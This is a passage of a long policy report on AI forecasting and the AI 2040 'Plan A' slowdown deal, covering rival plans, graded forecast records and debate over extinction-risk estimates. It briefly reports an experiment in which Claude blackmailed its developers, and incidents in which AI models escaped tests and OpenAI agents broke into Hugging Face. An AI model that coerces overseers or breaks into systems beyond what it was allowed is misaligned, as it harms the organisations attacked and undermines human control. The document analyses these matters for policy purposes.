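| Crude slowdown | 50% | 35% |
| No slowdown (Plan D) | 20% | 20% |

The calculation for Plan A is 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 20 = 57.5. Plan A still comes first, but its lead over Plan D falls from 75 points to 37.5. The co-author also estimates a risk of around 20 percent that a secret project overtakes the deal or is on track to do so. Including this risk would lower Plan A's figure further, though the two risks may overlap.

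These are one person's judgements about a plan that person helped write. They are still more useful than a bare ranking, because a reader who disagrees with a number can change it and see whether the order changes.

### Chips that could restart the race

Tom Davidson, who built the 2023 takeoff model, objects that Plan A keeps adding chips that companies could use for AI research if the deal collapsed. Larsen quotes him calling these chips "dry tinder". If a tenfold cut in compute makes takeoff six times slower, a tenfold increase might make it six times faster, shortening a one-year takeoff to two months.

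Plan A's answer is *mutually assured compute destruction*. After the deal, the United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China builds its own in Canada. Neither could defend them for long, so if the deal collapsed, each would destroy its own chips before the other could seize them. Both would then fall back on a smaller stock, agreed in advance and roughly in proportion to the balance of power before the deal. According to *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, the two countries would be more likely to fight over the sites if they were further from the rival. One side might also keep its chips, or neither might bother to destroy the other's.

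This clever idea depends on each government destroying its most valuable chips just as the race resumes. A government would do so only if it was sure of losing them otherwise. If it thought it could hold the site for a few more weeks, or had hidden spare chips elsewhere, it would be tempted to wait.

Larsen suggests a variant that would limit compute instead of algorithms, which would avoid much of the problem and be easier to enforce. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, a staff member at Lightcone, which helped produce the scenario, estimated that in many cases this could gain 15 to 30 years by itself. An author replied that it was one of about five plans that could compete with Plan A. The variant's weakness is that published algorithms would keep improving, so a secret project would need fewer chips every year. Developers would also have less compute for the safety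 tax.

By the co-author's figures, dry tinder matters more for choosing between these two versions than for deciding whether to slow down at all. Even if the collapse of the deal left no chance of a great future, Plan A would have a 47.5 percent chance of one (a 50 percent chance that the deal lasts, times a 95 percent chance of a great future if it does). That is more than twice the figure for Plan D. But this result depends heavily on the 95 percent estimate. If a lasting deal led to a great future only 40 percent of the time, Plan A would offer a 20 percent chance, the same as no slowdown.

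### The case for an indefinite halt

Plan S would stop frontier AI development for at least a few years and probably much longer. Larsen says its variants differ in their conditions for resuming work, such as progress on alignment, reliable lie detectors or people with enhanced intelligence.

*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) describes a treaty to halt this development, based on work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. An international body would monitor AI development, ban large training runs and restrict research. Countries that broke the treaty could face sanctions or the destruction of their AI infrastructure. Scher acknowledges that inspectors would find it hard to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work.

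Supporters of a halt tend to think the research itself is the danger. One of them, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, put the chance of extinction or loss of human control at 98 percent if research continues roughly as it has. The commenter feared that somebody would discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce a superintelligence on modest hardware. Because research is public under Plan A, everyone would then have access to the algorithm.

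The authors replied that the plan does try to slow work on algorithms, and that stopping researchers from talking to one another would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant asked what would happen if the American and Chinese governments both knew of such an algorithm and kept it secret. Either could then run it without telling the other. Still, one of the authors wrote that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

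Their main reason for preferring Plan A is that a halt would have to last longer. If a deal has a 50 percent chance of failing in ten years, and the risk is the same every year, it fails with a probability of about 6.7 percent a year. The chance that it lasts 25 years is:

*0.5^(25/10) ≈ 0.18*

Suppose a 25-year halt were certain to lead to a great future if it lasted, and a failed halt left the world with Plan D's 20 percent chance of one. With an 18 percent chance of the halt lasting, the overall chance of a great future would be 0.18 × 100 + 0.82 × 20, or about 34 percent, well below Plan A's 57.5 percent.

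This result depends heavily on the assumed yearly risk that a halt fails. If that risk were half as large, perhaps because "no large training runs" is a simpler rule than a moving ceiling, the halt's overall chance would rise to about 54 percent, close to Plan A's. But a halt might instead fail sooner, because it would give voters and companies fewer benefits to protect. Nobody has good evidence on either point.

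The difficulty of alignment matters just as much. At the original failure rate, Plan A beats the halt only if a version that lasts ten years has at least a 48 percent chance of leading to a great future. The co-author puts that chance at 95 percent. The commenter who expects disaster from almost any continued research would presumably put it far below 48 percent, and so could accept every estimate about treaties and still choose the halt.

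Astral Codex Ten gives other reasons for not waiting too long. Chips and algorithms will probably keep improving, and once an ordinary university could train a dangerous AI, inspectors couldn't find every offender. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics also remain possible while people wait for AI that might help prevent them. A halt that also dismantled chip factories could deal with the first problem. When a reader suggested this, one of the authors said it might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried that a secret project with 100,000 chips would have a larger advantage in a world with few other chips.

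### Would governments cooperate?

An interviewer for the legal publication Lawfare joked that it would be nice to assume every policy idea came to fruition, and Kokotajlo agreed that the scenario basically did this. The authors tried to show why accepting the deal would be in China's interests, but they didn't hold the American government to the same standard.

That conflicts with the project's own test, which is whether everyone in a story is acting on their incentives. One reader objected that governments often don't, citing President Trump's tariffs. The AI Futures Project replied that needing a major actor to go against its incentives is "a mark against the plan" but not necessarily fatal, provided there is an argument that the actor will do so. By this standard, the project needs to explain why American presidents would keep the deal for more than a decade. Part of its answer is that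 trustworthy AI forecasters will show voters and politicians which policies work. But the best of these systems would arrive after 2029, too late to help bring about the deal.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement raised an alternative that the plan overlooks. A president who believed superintelligence was coming, and who knew how unpopular AI companies were, might take them over. American law gives the government some of the necessary powers. A takeover would also be easier to explain in an election campaign than joint inspections with China.

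Other critics doubt that the two countries could agree on terms. China may refuse a deal that preserves America's lead, which America may be unwilling to give up. This objection is hardly decisive, since both have signed arms control treaties that once looked unlikely, but it makes the details of the offer important.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no decision procedures. The plan describes in detail how governments would watch each other's compute and how they could destroy it, but not how they would settle a disagreement, such as when American regulators want to raise the ceiling and Chinese regulators think it unsafe. Supporters would point to public research, which *Total research transparency would be nice* calls the main mechanism for deciding on regulation, because both sides can see the same evidence. Shared evidence should help with disputes about facts,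 but it won't help much if one country has more to gain from a higher ceiling and is willing to take a larger risk.

### One detailed plan and several sketches

Larsen says nobody has publicly worked out a rival plan as a scenario in nearly as much depth as Plan A. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one author said that the stories for Plans S and B were less detailed and that he had "trailed off" without a definite outcome.

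This doesn't clearly favour Plan A. Critics can attack its data centres in Mongolia because it specifies the location, while a sketch of Plan S gives them less to criticise. But writing Plan A in detail also created many chances to fix its problems, for example by adding the crash programme for verification. Nobody has yet found and fixed Plan S's equivalent of the missing inspection equipment.

The probabilities of a great future have a similar problem. They compare Plan A "carried out well" with a slowdown that is crude by definition, so the 45-point gap reflects both the choice of plan and how well it is carried out. A fairer comparison would also need figures for a clumsy Plan A and for well-designed limits on compute. If a clumsy Plan A scored below the crude slowdown, a government that doubted its own competence would have good reason to choose the slowdown.

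Plan A also has many parts that need to work together. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* argues that AI safety relies too heavily on long chains of conditions, and recommends keeping several independent routes to success open. In *Plan A by AI 2040*, a reviewer largely endorses Plan A but expects it to change in practice.

Larsen wants people to write competing scenarios, including some for plans that are worse than Plan A but easier to carry out. The candidates are Plan S, strict American regulation before any treaty, an agreement to limit countries' stocks of chips, and a single international project that stays well ahead of everyone else. To make the comparison fair, supporters of each plan could write its scenario using the same assumptions about AI, and its opponents could choose what goes wrong, such as a hostile new president or a war over Taiwan. The same forecasters could then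 estimate how each plan does on the same outcome.

Plan A, an international halt and a limit on chips all require ways to find chips and check what people are doing with them. A government could therefore start developing the equipment now, without waiting for the results or choosing among the three agreements.

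## How accurate have the forecasts been, and is that accurate enough for policy?

Plan A predicts that AI companies will build AI smarter than humans within one to ten years. Nobody can check that yet, but the dates have passed for some earlier forecasts by the same writers and by other people.

### How two authors graded *AI 2027*

In February 2026, two of the scenario's authors compared its predictions for 2025 with events. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated that progress on the things they could measure had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. They used a multiplier, in which 1 means that reality is keeping up with the story and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast. In its simplest form, the idea is:

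*pace = progress that happened / progress the scenario predicted for the same period*

*AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI systems fix real software bugs, would rise from 72 percent to 85 percent by mid-2025. The actual best score was 74.5 percent, so progress was about a fifth as fast as predicted. Other predictions were much more accurate.

| | *AI 2027* | What happened |
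|---|---|---|
| Leading company's yearly revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Its lead over American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Most of the descriptions held up too. By July 2025 some AI agents could book a trip, but few people used them, as the story had predicted. Some predictions were easy. The story's account of how companies train models to follow a written specification was already true when it was published, as its writers admit.

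The overall grade depends heavily on how the grader averages the predictions. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about compute. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean pace of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category instead, which gave a harsher grade of 58 to 66 percent. They reasonably consider compute a weaker indicator of the pace of AI than capabilities.

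A forecast's measured accuracy can also depend on which version of it is checked. METR's time horizon at 80 percent success grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the forecasters' 2025 model that matched the scenario's dates, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve they had shared with readers, which contained an error.

One of the lowest scores, 17 percent, was for how much AI speeds up AI research. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, a grader said this was mostly because the group had lowered its estimate of the starting level. A comment from the AI Futures Project said the group's estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025. A year of real progress therefore added little to the score.

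The grade has since risen. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace at roughly 70 to 90 percent and used 75 percent to calculate dates. The two grades aren't strictly comparable, because the later one leaves out the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the SWE-bench miss, and the late-2025 predictions about compute.

The August review also found clearer misses. In the story, the Chinese government consolidates the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but the authors see no sign that it has done so. They also expected AI to become more prominent in the public mind, but the survey they chose to measure this shows no change. They doubt that leading companies have reached the story's level of security, since those companies can't yet protect themselves against their own AI agents.

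To turn a pace into dates, the authors stretch the calendar. *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, and its takeoff lasts from the beginning to the end of 2027, or from about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65 percent speed:

*21 / 0.65 ≈ 32 months, and 33 / 0.65 ≈ 51 months*

The takeoff would then run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo shifted these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected growth in compute and staff to slow. At 75 percent speed, without adjusting for that slowdown, an AI system that could replace a company's coders would arrive in mid-2027.

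Authors who grade their own forecasts have an incentive to be generous, although these two published their spreadsheet and gave reasons for most grades. A harder problem is that a story doesn't show how confident its authors were in each event. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent to the exact goals that the scenario's AI systems develop, so it will hardly count against him if real systems develop different ones.

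### An older story and an older model

An outside reader graded Kokotajlo's 2021 story in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025).

| Predictions for | Correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| All three years | 19 | 9 | 7 |

(The original's totals of 8 and 6 in the last two columns don't match its rows.) The share of fully correct predictions falls from 78 percent in the first year to 44 percent in the third, as expected when each year builds on the last.

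The story underestimated some developments and overestimated others. It has AI matching expert Diplomacy players in 2025, but Meta's Cicero system was already competitive with strong human players in 2022. It also gives AI propaganda a large role, and Second Thoughts quotes an *AI 2027* author conceding that such propaganda "hasn't been as effective as feared".

This is still an impressive record for a story that came out more than a year before ChatGPT. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls it a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history", though one of Kokotajlo's co-authors wrote that. People also remember the story partly because it did well. If fifty people had written such histories in 2021, the best would look good even if all fifty had been guessing.

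Models have a mixed record too. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy published a model that estimated the compute needed for AGI partly from comparisons with the human brain. A reader's comment under Lifland and Kokotajlo's post quotes a retrospective by Scott Alexander, who found that she had been close on spending and on the price of computation. But she had assumed that algorithms improve by about 30 percent a year, and Alexander puts the true figure at about 200 percent. Over five years, the first rate makes algorithms about 3.7 times as efficient (1.3⁵) and the second 243 times (3⁵). This error and a few smaller ones in the same direction ruined the forecast.

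### Experts who guessed too low

*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred, while the Forecasting Research Institute's panel has underestimated it. In the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, would be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed.

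The institute concludes that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. In 2025, it found that experts and superforecasters had also underestimated scores on three older tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

A government can't correct for this by assuming that everything will happen sooner than experts think, because some forecasts are too high. In the survey behind Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, forecasters expected a SWE-bench Verified score of 88 percent by the end of 2025, and the actual score was 81 percent. But they expected only about half as much revenue as the leading AI companies earned. *2025 in AI predictions* lists a public forecast of 75 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The best score was 37.2 percent.

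### How far the dates move

Forecasters have also changed their minds about when AGI will arrive. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) lists the years by which Kokotajlo and Lifland gave AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving. Here AGI means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half that *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April.

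| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | Unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The oldest entries are rough. Kokotajlo's date of 2070, for example, is a guess based on the 30 percent chance he gave a related event of happening by 2040.

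Forecasters can reasonably change their minds, but a long run of changes in one direction may be a fault, because a forecaster who could have expected the next change should already have made it. Lifland's median date moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025. He then moved it later in 2025 because he had corrected errors in a model and seen a trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down, and earlier again in 2026 because AI coding had improved faster than he expected.

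Some reported changes in the forecasts were partly misreadings. The Guardian, the Independent and other newspapers compared the forecasters' earlier most likely year with a new median, which made the delay look larger than it was.

The August 2026 update moved the dates slightly earlier and clarified that they now assume AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. A reader who takes them as predictions of what will happen will expect AGI too soon. But dates based on this assumption are more useful for judging a policy that would slow AI, because they show when AGI would arrive without the policy.

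Three separate methods, based on time horizons, company revenue and the speed-up that programmers get from AI, gave similar dates in that update. Kokotajlo is slightly more confident because of this. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the inputs, and the authors admit that they may have been unconsciously confirming what they already believed.

Forecasts from crowds and surveys have also shifted. The median forecast in Grace and colleagues' survey of AI researchers moved 13 years earlier between one edition and the next. According to Sarma and colleagues, rewording a question can shift the answer by a similar amount, 10 to 15 years, even when its definition of AGI stays the same. Metaculus forecasters once thought AGI was 50 years away. By the end of 2024 their median was 2031, and by July 2026 it had moved later, to October 2032.

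These dates refer to different events and carry different conditions.

| Forecasters | Event | Condition | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Machines outperform humans at every task | Science continues without major disruption | 2047 |
| Metaculus crowd, July 2026 | One system passes a long Turing test, assembles a model car and passes tests of knowledge and coding | None | October 2032 |
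| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AI beats 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost | It happens before 2100 | 2050 |

The 50 percent chance of AGI by 2050 in the last row assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gives that an 80 percent chance, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent. Under the same condition, the experts give a 75 percent chance by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50 percent in roughly 2057. The panel's superforecasters give a conditional date of 2047 instead of 2050.

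The Forecasting Research Institute once oversimplified a result. It reported a 23 percent chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, but it had asked the experts what share of the panel would later say that progress had been rapid. The institute changed its report after critics pointed this out, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

A median also doesn't show how much the experts differ. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. Two governments that each relied on a different expert could therefore get very different dates.

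### What a good record can show

A count of hits and misses means little without the probability assigned to each prediction. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the industry, has graded 69 of its own predictions as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Thirty-three hits is almost exactly what we would expect if each prediction had been given a 50 percent chance, but far too few if each had been given 90 percent.

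Forecasts should be judged by their *calibration*. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she considers 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time. Checking this requires many resolved questions, which exist for near-term AI progress. For example, 69 of 111 questions that Open Philanthropy (2023) commissioned from Metaculus in 2019 had clear answers by June 2023.

Some larger claims can also be checked soon. Anthropic has predicted that powerful AI will arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* proposes counting that prediction as clearly false if AI obviously can't do things such as fully or almost fully automate AI research at the start of July 2027. Its author expects the prediction to fail.

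Forecasts of catastrophe are different. In a 2022 tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute organised, the median AI expert gave AI a 3 percent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38 percent. Suppose that 2100 arrives and humanity is still here. The experts had considered this 97 percent likely and the superforecasters 99.62 percent likely, so the result favours the superforecasters by a factor of only:

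*0.9962 / 0.97 ≈ 1.03*

Waiting almost eighty years would barely help anyone decide between the forecasts of extinction from AI, because nobody could check them after an extinction, and survival would be only weak evidence against the experts' 3 percent. If the risk were 3 percent, the chance that a hundred separate worlds would all survive is about 5 percent (0.97¹⁰⁰), so it would take about that many survivals to make the experts' estimate look implausible.

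A good general record doesn't show that a forecaster is accurate about rare dangers. Forecasting tournaments often use a score in which the expected penalty for a wrong probability is the square of the error. A forecaster who says 70 percent when the right figure is 60 percent loses 0.1² = 0.01. One who says 3 percent when the right figure is 0.38 percent is nearly eight times too high but loses only about 0.0007, so she could overestimate every rare danger by that much and still rank near the top.

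Skill at forecasting AI benchmarks may not carry over to forecasting catastrophes. Next year's benchmark scores can be predicted by extending a curve. Predicting a catastrophe also requires judging whether AI systems will be misaligned, whether their developers will notice and whether anyone can stop the systems. Readers of Lifland and Kokotajlo's post about *AI 2027* pointed out that people can check the scenario's figures for revenue and coding, but not yet its claims about alignment. The scenario's success in 2025 is some evidence that it is right about the pace of AI, but much weaker evidence that the race it describes would end in disaster.

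Forecasts of a policy's effect are even harder to grade, because nobody sees what would have happened without the policy. A forecaster who correctly predicted that a treaty would pass may still have been wrong about its effects.

### Should governments ignore estimates of extinction risk?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think these problems make forecasts of existential risk unfit for guiding policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways to justify a probability.

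One way to estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction is to count similar past events, as an insurer does with car accidents. But AI has never caused an extinction, and the choice of comparison, such as species that humans have wiped out, is subjective. Another way is to calculate the probability from a theory. Astronomers can estimate the danger from large asteroids because they understand orbits and have records of smaller impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI catastrophe. That leaves personal judgement, and nobody can check whether anyone's judgement is reliable on this question.

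Narayanan and Kapoor also make an argument about legitimacy: when a democratic government restricts what people may do, it owes them reasons they can examine. They don't think a number that experts disagree about and nobody can verify is a good enough reason.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025) proposes that governments put resilience first, meaning the ability to limit damage of any kind and recover from it. For example, governments would strengthen defences against cyberattacks, collect reports of AI accidents and hire people who understand the technology. Much of this resembles the robust policies that planners look for under deep uncertainty.

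Narayanan and Kapoor are much more sceptical of policies that restrict who may build powerful AI. Such policies are hard to enforce and leave a few companies in charge of systems that everyone depends on, so one failure could do widespread damage.

### What refusing to estimate implies

Supporters of forecasting can reply that a government which refuses to estimate a risk still has to act, and its action implies a judgement about the risk. If the government cares only about expected costs and benefits, it should adopt a policy when:

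*p × r × H > C*

A policy is worthwhile if *p* × *r* × *H* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the probability of the catastrophe without the policy, *r* is the share of that probability the policy removes, *H* is the harm and *C* is the cost of the policy. If the harm is valued at $100 trillion, a policy that costs $20 billion and removes a tenth of the risk is worthwhile when *p* is above 0.2 percent. That valuation is roughly a year of world output, which is very low for human extinction. A government that rejects the policy because all the estimates are unreliable is acting as if *p* were below 0.2 percent.

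The same calculation shows when poor forecasts are accurate enough. The experts' 3 percent and the superforecasters' 0.38 percent are both above the 0.2 percent threshold, so both groups would support the policy even though their forecasts differ by a factor of about eight. If the policy cost $100 billion, the threshold would rise to 1 percent. The experts would then support it, the superforecasters would reject it, and the government would have no good way to decide which group to believe.

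Narayanan and Kapoor have a fair answer to part of this. A government can reject a policy because its supporters haven't made their case, or because it violates people's rights, without believing that the risk is below any particular figure. The true risk could also be far outside the range of published estimates. And *r* is at least as uncertain as *p*, and could be negative if restrictions on AI leave society more fragile.

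But resilience also depends on a forecast. It works if the first serious failures are small enough to recover from and there is time to learn from them. Someone who thinks a takeoff could last a year and end with people losing control has little reason to rely on recovery. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, with people keeping control of it. They may be right, but this is also a forecast, and their critics can ask for its track record.

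The objection is therefore strong against a government that treats the 3 percent figure as a measurement. It is weaker against one that asks how high the risk would have to be for a policy to make sense, because a minister can often answer that without a precise estimate of the risk.

### What the two camps agree on

In November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and several *AI 2027* authors published a joint statement in the magazine Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agree that AI will be at least as important as the internet, but that it will remain a normal technology until somebody builds a much stronger form of AGI. They also agree that this stronger AGI may not arrive this decade, but would not be a normal technology if it arrived and spread in the near future. They still disagree about how soon it is likely to arrive and how quickly it would change the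 world.

They can make their shared recommendations without settling that. Both groups want AI companies to be more transparent and to accept audits, and they want governments to employ people who can follow what the companies are doing. They regard alignment as unsolved and oppose putting AI in charge of important decisions or critical systems. They think wider use of AI in the economy is generally good. Both consider a secret intelligence explosion inside one company dangerous enough that governments should watch for it, even though only one group thinks it is at all likely.

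The statement doesn't recommend a cap on compute or a treaty with China. Those measures would cost far more than audits and reporting, so a government considering them would need at least a rough idea of how likely the catastrophe is.

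## What does publishing a forecast do to the events it describes?

Unlike a weather forecast, an AI forecast can affect the events it describes, because its readers include people who fund, build and regulate AI. Sarma and colleagues therefore warn decision-makers not to treat AGI forecasts as neutral observations. Predictions of fast progress attract money and talent, which may speed progress up, while predictions of slow progress may reduce investment or make people complacent.

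One example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The semiconductor industry used it as the baseline for planning, so each company had to keep up with that pace or fall behind its competitors. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". The shared forecast was useful because chip makers, investors and governments could all plan around the same dates. A shared date for AGI could help governments prepare in the same way, but it could also push companies to try to build AGI sooner.

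### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Suppose a forecaster thinks a disaster has a 60 percent chance of happening if nobody acts. Suppose also that each percentage point in her published warning, *p*, prompts enough precautions to lower the risk by half a point. The risk after publication is:

*risk = 60 − 0.5 × p*

Suppose a disaster has a 60 percent chance of happening if no forecast is published, and each percentage point in a published forecast lowers that risk by half a point. If a forecaster publishes 60 percent, the risk falls to 30 percent, half her forecast. The only accurate forecast is 40 percent, because 60 − 0.5 × 40 = 40. But higher forecasts lower the risk more, and publishing 100 percent would cut it to 10 percent. A forecaster who wants to prevent the disaster therefore has a reason to exaggerate, at least until readers notice and stop reacting.

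Sometimes no single risk figure can be correct once it is published. For example, a government might act only if the published risk is at least 50 percent, and acting might cut the risk from 60 percent to 10 percent. Publishing a figure of 50 percent or more would then make the true risk 10 percent, while publishing a lower figure would leave it at 60 percent. The forecaster can avoid this problem by publishing two conditional forecasts, 60 percent if the government doesn't act and 10 percent if it does. Both stay correct whatever the government decides, although only one can be tested against what happens.

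A forecast of a race can have the opposite effect. Two governments might each race only if they think the other probably will. In that case, a widely believed forecast of a 90 percent chance of a race would start one, and a widely believed forecast of 10 percent would prevent it. Either forecast would score well for accuracy, but the score wouldn't show what would have happened without a published forecast. *AI 2027* could push its readers toward a race or away from one. An American official who believes that China will stay only a few months behind could decide to seek a deal or to build faster.

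These reactions make a forecaster's record harder to interpret. The August 2026 dates from Lifland and colleagues, for example, assume that nobody holds AI back. That is reasonable, since forecasters who want AI to slow down shouldn't be marked wrong if it does. But if AGI arrives three years later than they predicted, somebody will have to work out how much of the delay came from deliberate restraint and how much from AI being harder to build than they thought. If restraint accounts for one of those years, their forecast was off by two. Critics and supporters will probably disagree about how much restraint contributed, so it would help if forecasters said in advance what would count as a slowdown and who should measure it.

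### Attention is easier to show than effect

*AI 2027* drew almost a million visitors to its website within a few weeks, according to its team. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours podcast, say that millions of people have read it. US Vice President J.D. Vance said in 2025 that he had read it and was seriously worried, according to the Croatian news site tportal.

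Vance also worried that a pause might harm America in its race with China. Some readers of *AI 2027* concluded that it had failed to change his mind, while others saw success in a vice president discussing a pause at all. Nobody outside his office knows what he would have said if he hadn't read it. American officials had treated new technology as a contest with China for years, so the scenario deserves little credit or blame for his answer.

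Nobody appears to have shown that *AI 2027* or *AI 2040: Plan A* changed a law or a government decision. Congress has become more interested in the dangers that both describe. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reports on a House hearing in June 2025, less than three months after *AI 2027* came out, at which members asked about losing control of superintelligence and about automated AI research. The timing alone doesn't show that *AI 2027* prompted these questions, because the members were also responding to a witness's testimony and to an experiment in which Anthropic's AI model Claude had blackmailed its developers. In the same period, Congress seemed ready to ban states from regulating AI for a decade.

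The stronger alarm of September 2026 had other causes as well. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* traces it to a researcher who quit Anthropic on 8 September with a public warning, an essay four days later by Anthropic's chief executive urging companies to slow down, and reports that AI models had escaped from their tests and broken into other organisations' systems. President Trump largely rejected the alarm. Several bills were under discussion, but none seemed close to becoming law before the midterm elections.

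The AI Futures Project reports that Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that the hearing focused partly on a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing code. Senators discussed legal liability, public reporting and the weakness of voluntary promises, but did not agree on what to do next. Five days later, Kokotajlo asked the New York City Council for more transparency and slower development, according to *AI Researchers Warn Of Catastrophic Risks During New York City Council Hearing* (RTTNews, 2026). His scenarios probably helped get him invited to testify, but the break-in would have given senators a reason to hold a hearing even if nobody had written a scenario.

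Similar wording isn't good evidence of influence either. The AI Futures Project published *How to pace the US frontier* on 5 August, and the essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He may have borrowed the phrase, or both may have picked it up from a wider conversation in the industry.

The influence of these scenarios on other forecasters is easier to trace. CFG, for example, drew on Kokotajlo's 2021 story and his advice, and Sarma and colleagues cite *AI 2027* and thank him for his feedback. The scenarios can still influence governments through other forecasters' work, but it is then hard to tell whose idea changed an official's mind.

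### How Plan A went down

Critics of *AI 2040* have been quicker to call it unrealistic than undesirable. A Semafor columnist wrote that it reads a bit like a fairy tale in which world leaders put aside politics and greed. He also thought its picture of prosperity might persuade more people than the fear in *AI 2027* had.

Rodriguez and Cox report that Plan A's authors give it, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening, and that Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if governments adopt it. He had already changed his estimate of the plan's chances by the time he spoke to Lawfare. Publishing such low odds could help to make the plan fail, because a politician may not want to spend effort on a plan that its own authors expect to fail.

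Kokotajlo hopes for a delayed effect. According to tportal, he expects an American president to panic about AI eventually and wants ideas such as Plan A to be part of the public debate by then. September 2026 was a small test of this strategy. The proposals described in The Straits Times include safety tests, reporting duties, a requirement that developers be able to shut down their systems, and Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a ban on superintelligence. None of them is a verified deal with China. But Congress was alarmed rather than panicking, and only a president could negotiate such a deal, so the result is weak evidence of what would happen in a worse crisis.

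### Why 2027 was not the authors' central estimate

The attention also spread a mistake about what the authors believed. A forecaster's *mode* is the single year she considers most likely. Her *median* is the date by which she thinks the event has a 50 percent chance of having happened. The two differ when the probabilities rise quickly and then fade slowly, as in this invented forecast:

| Year AGI arrives | Probability | Total so far |
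|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 15% | 20% |
| 2028 | 13% | 33% |
| 2029 | 11% | 44% |
| 2030 | 9% | 53% |
| 2031 to 2040 | 27% | 80% |
| Later or never | 20% | 100% |

The mode is 2027 and the median falls in 2030. This forecaster thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AGI will arrive by the end of 2027, so she would be surprised if it did. Neither the mode nor the median is enough for a government to plan with. A ministry that needs until the end of 2028 to prepare should look at the third row, which gives a 33 percent chance that AGI arrives before the ministry is ready.

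When work on *AI 2027* began, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median as well as his mode. According to Lifland and colleagues, his median had moved to 2028 by February 2025, two months before publication, and Lifland's was 2031 when the scenario came out. The team considered moving the story back a year but decided it would take too much work and change little of the argument. They mentioned the difference in a footnote, but readers paid more attention to the title.

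Some headlines gave earlier dates than the forecasts they described. In *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025), Kokotajlo said he now expected 2028, but the New York Times ran the interview under the heading "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". The business magazine Inc. later claimed in a headline that he predicted AI would end humanity in 2027. Even in the worse ending of the AI 2027 scenario, AI doesn't kill people until 2030.

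The confusion grew when newspapers compared the old mode with the output of the authors' new model. Kokotajlo's new median of December 2030 is about three and a half years later than the old mode of mid-2027, but about two and a half years later than his old median, taken as mid-2028.

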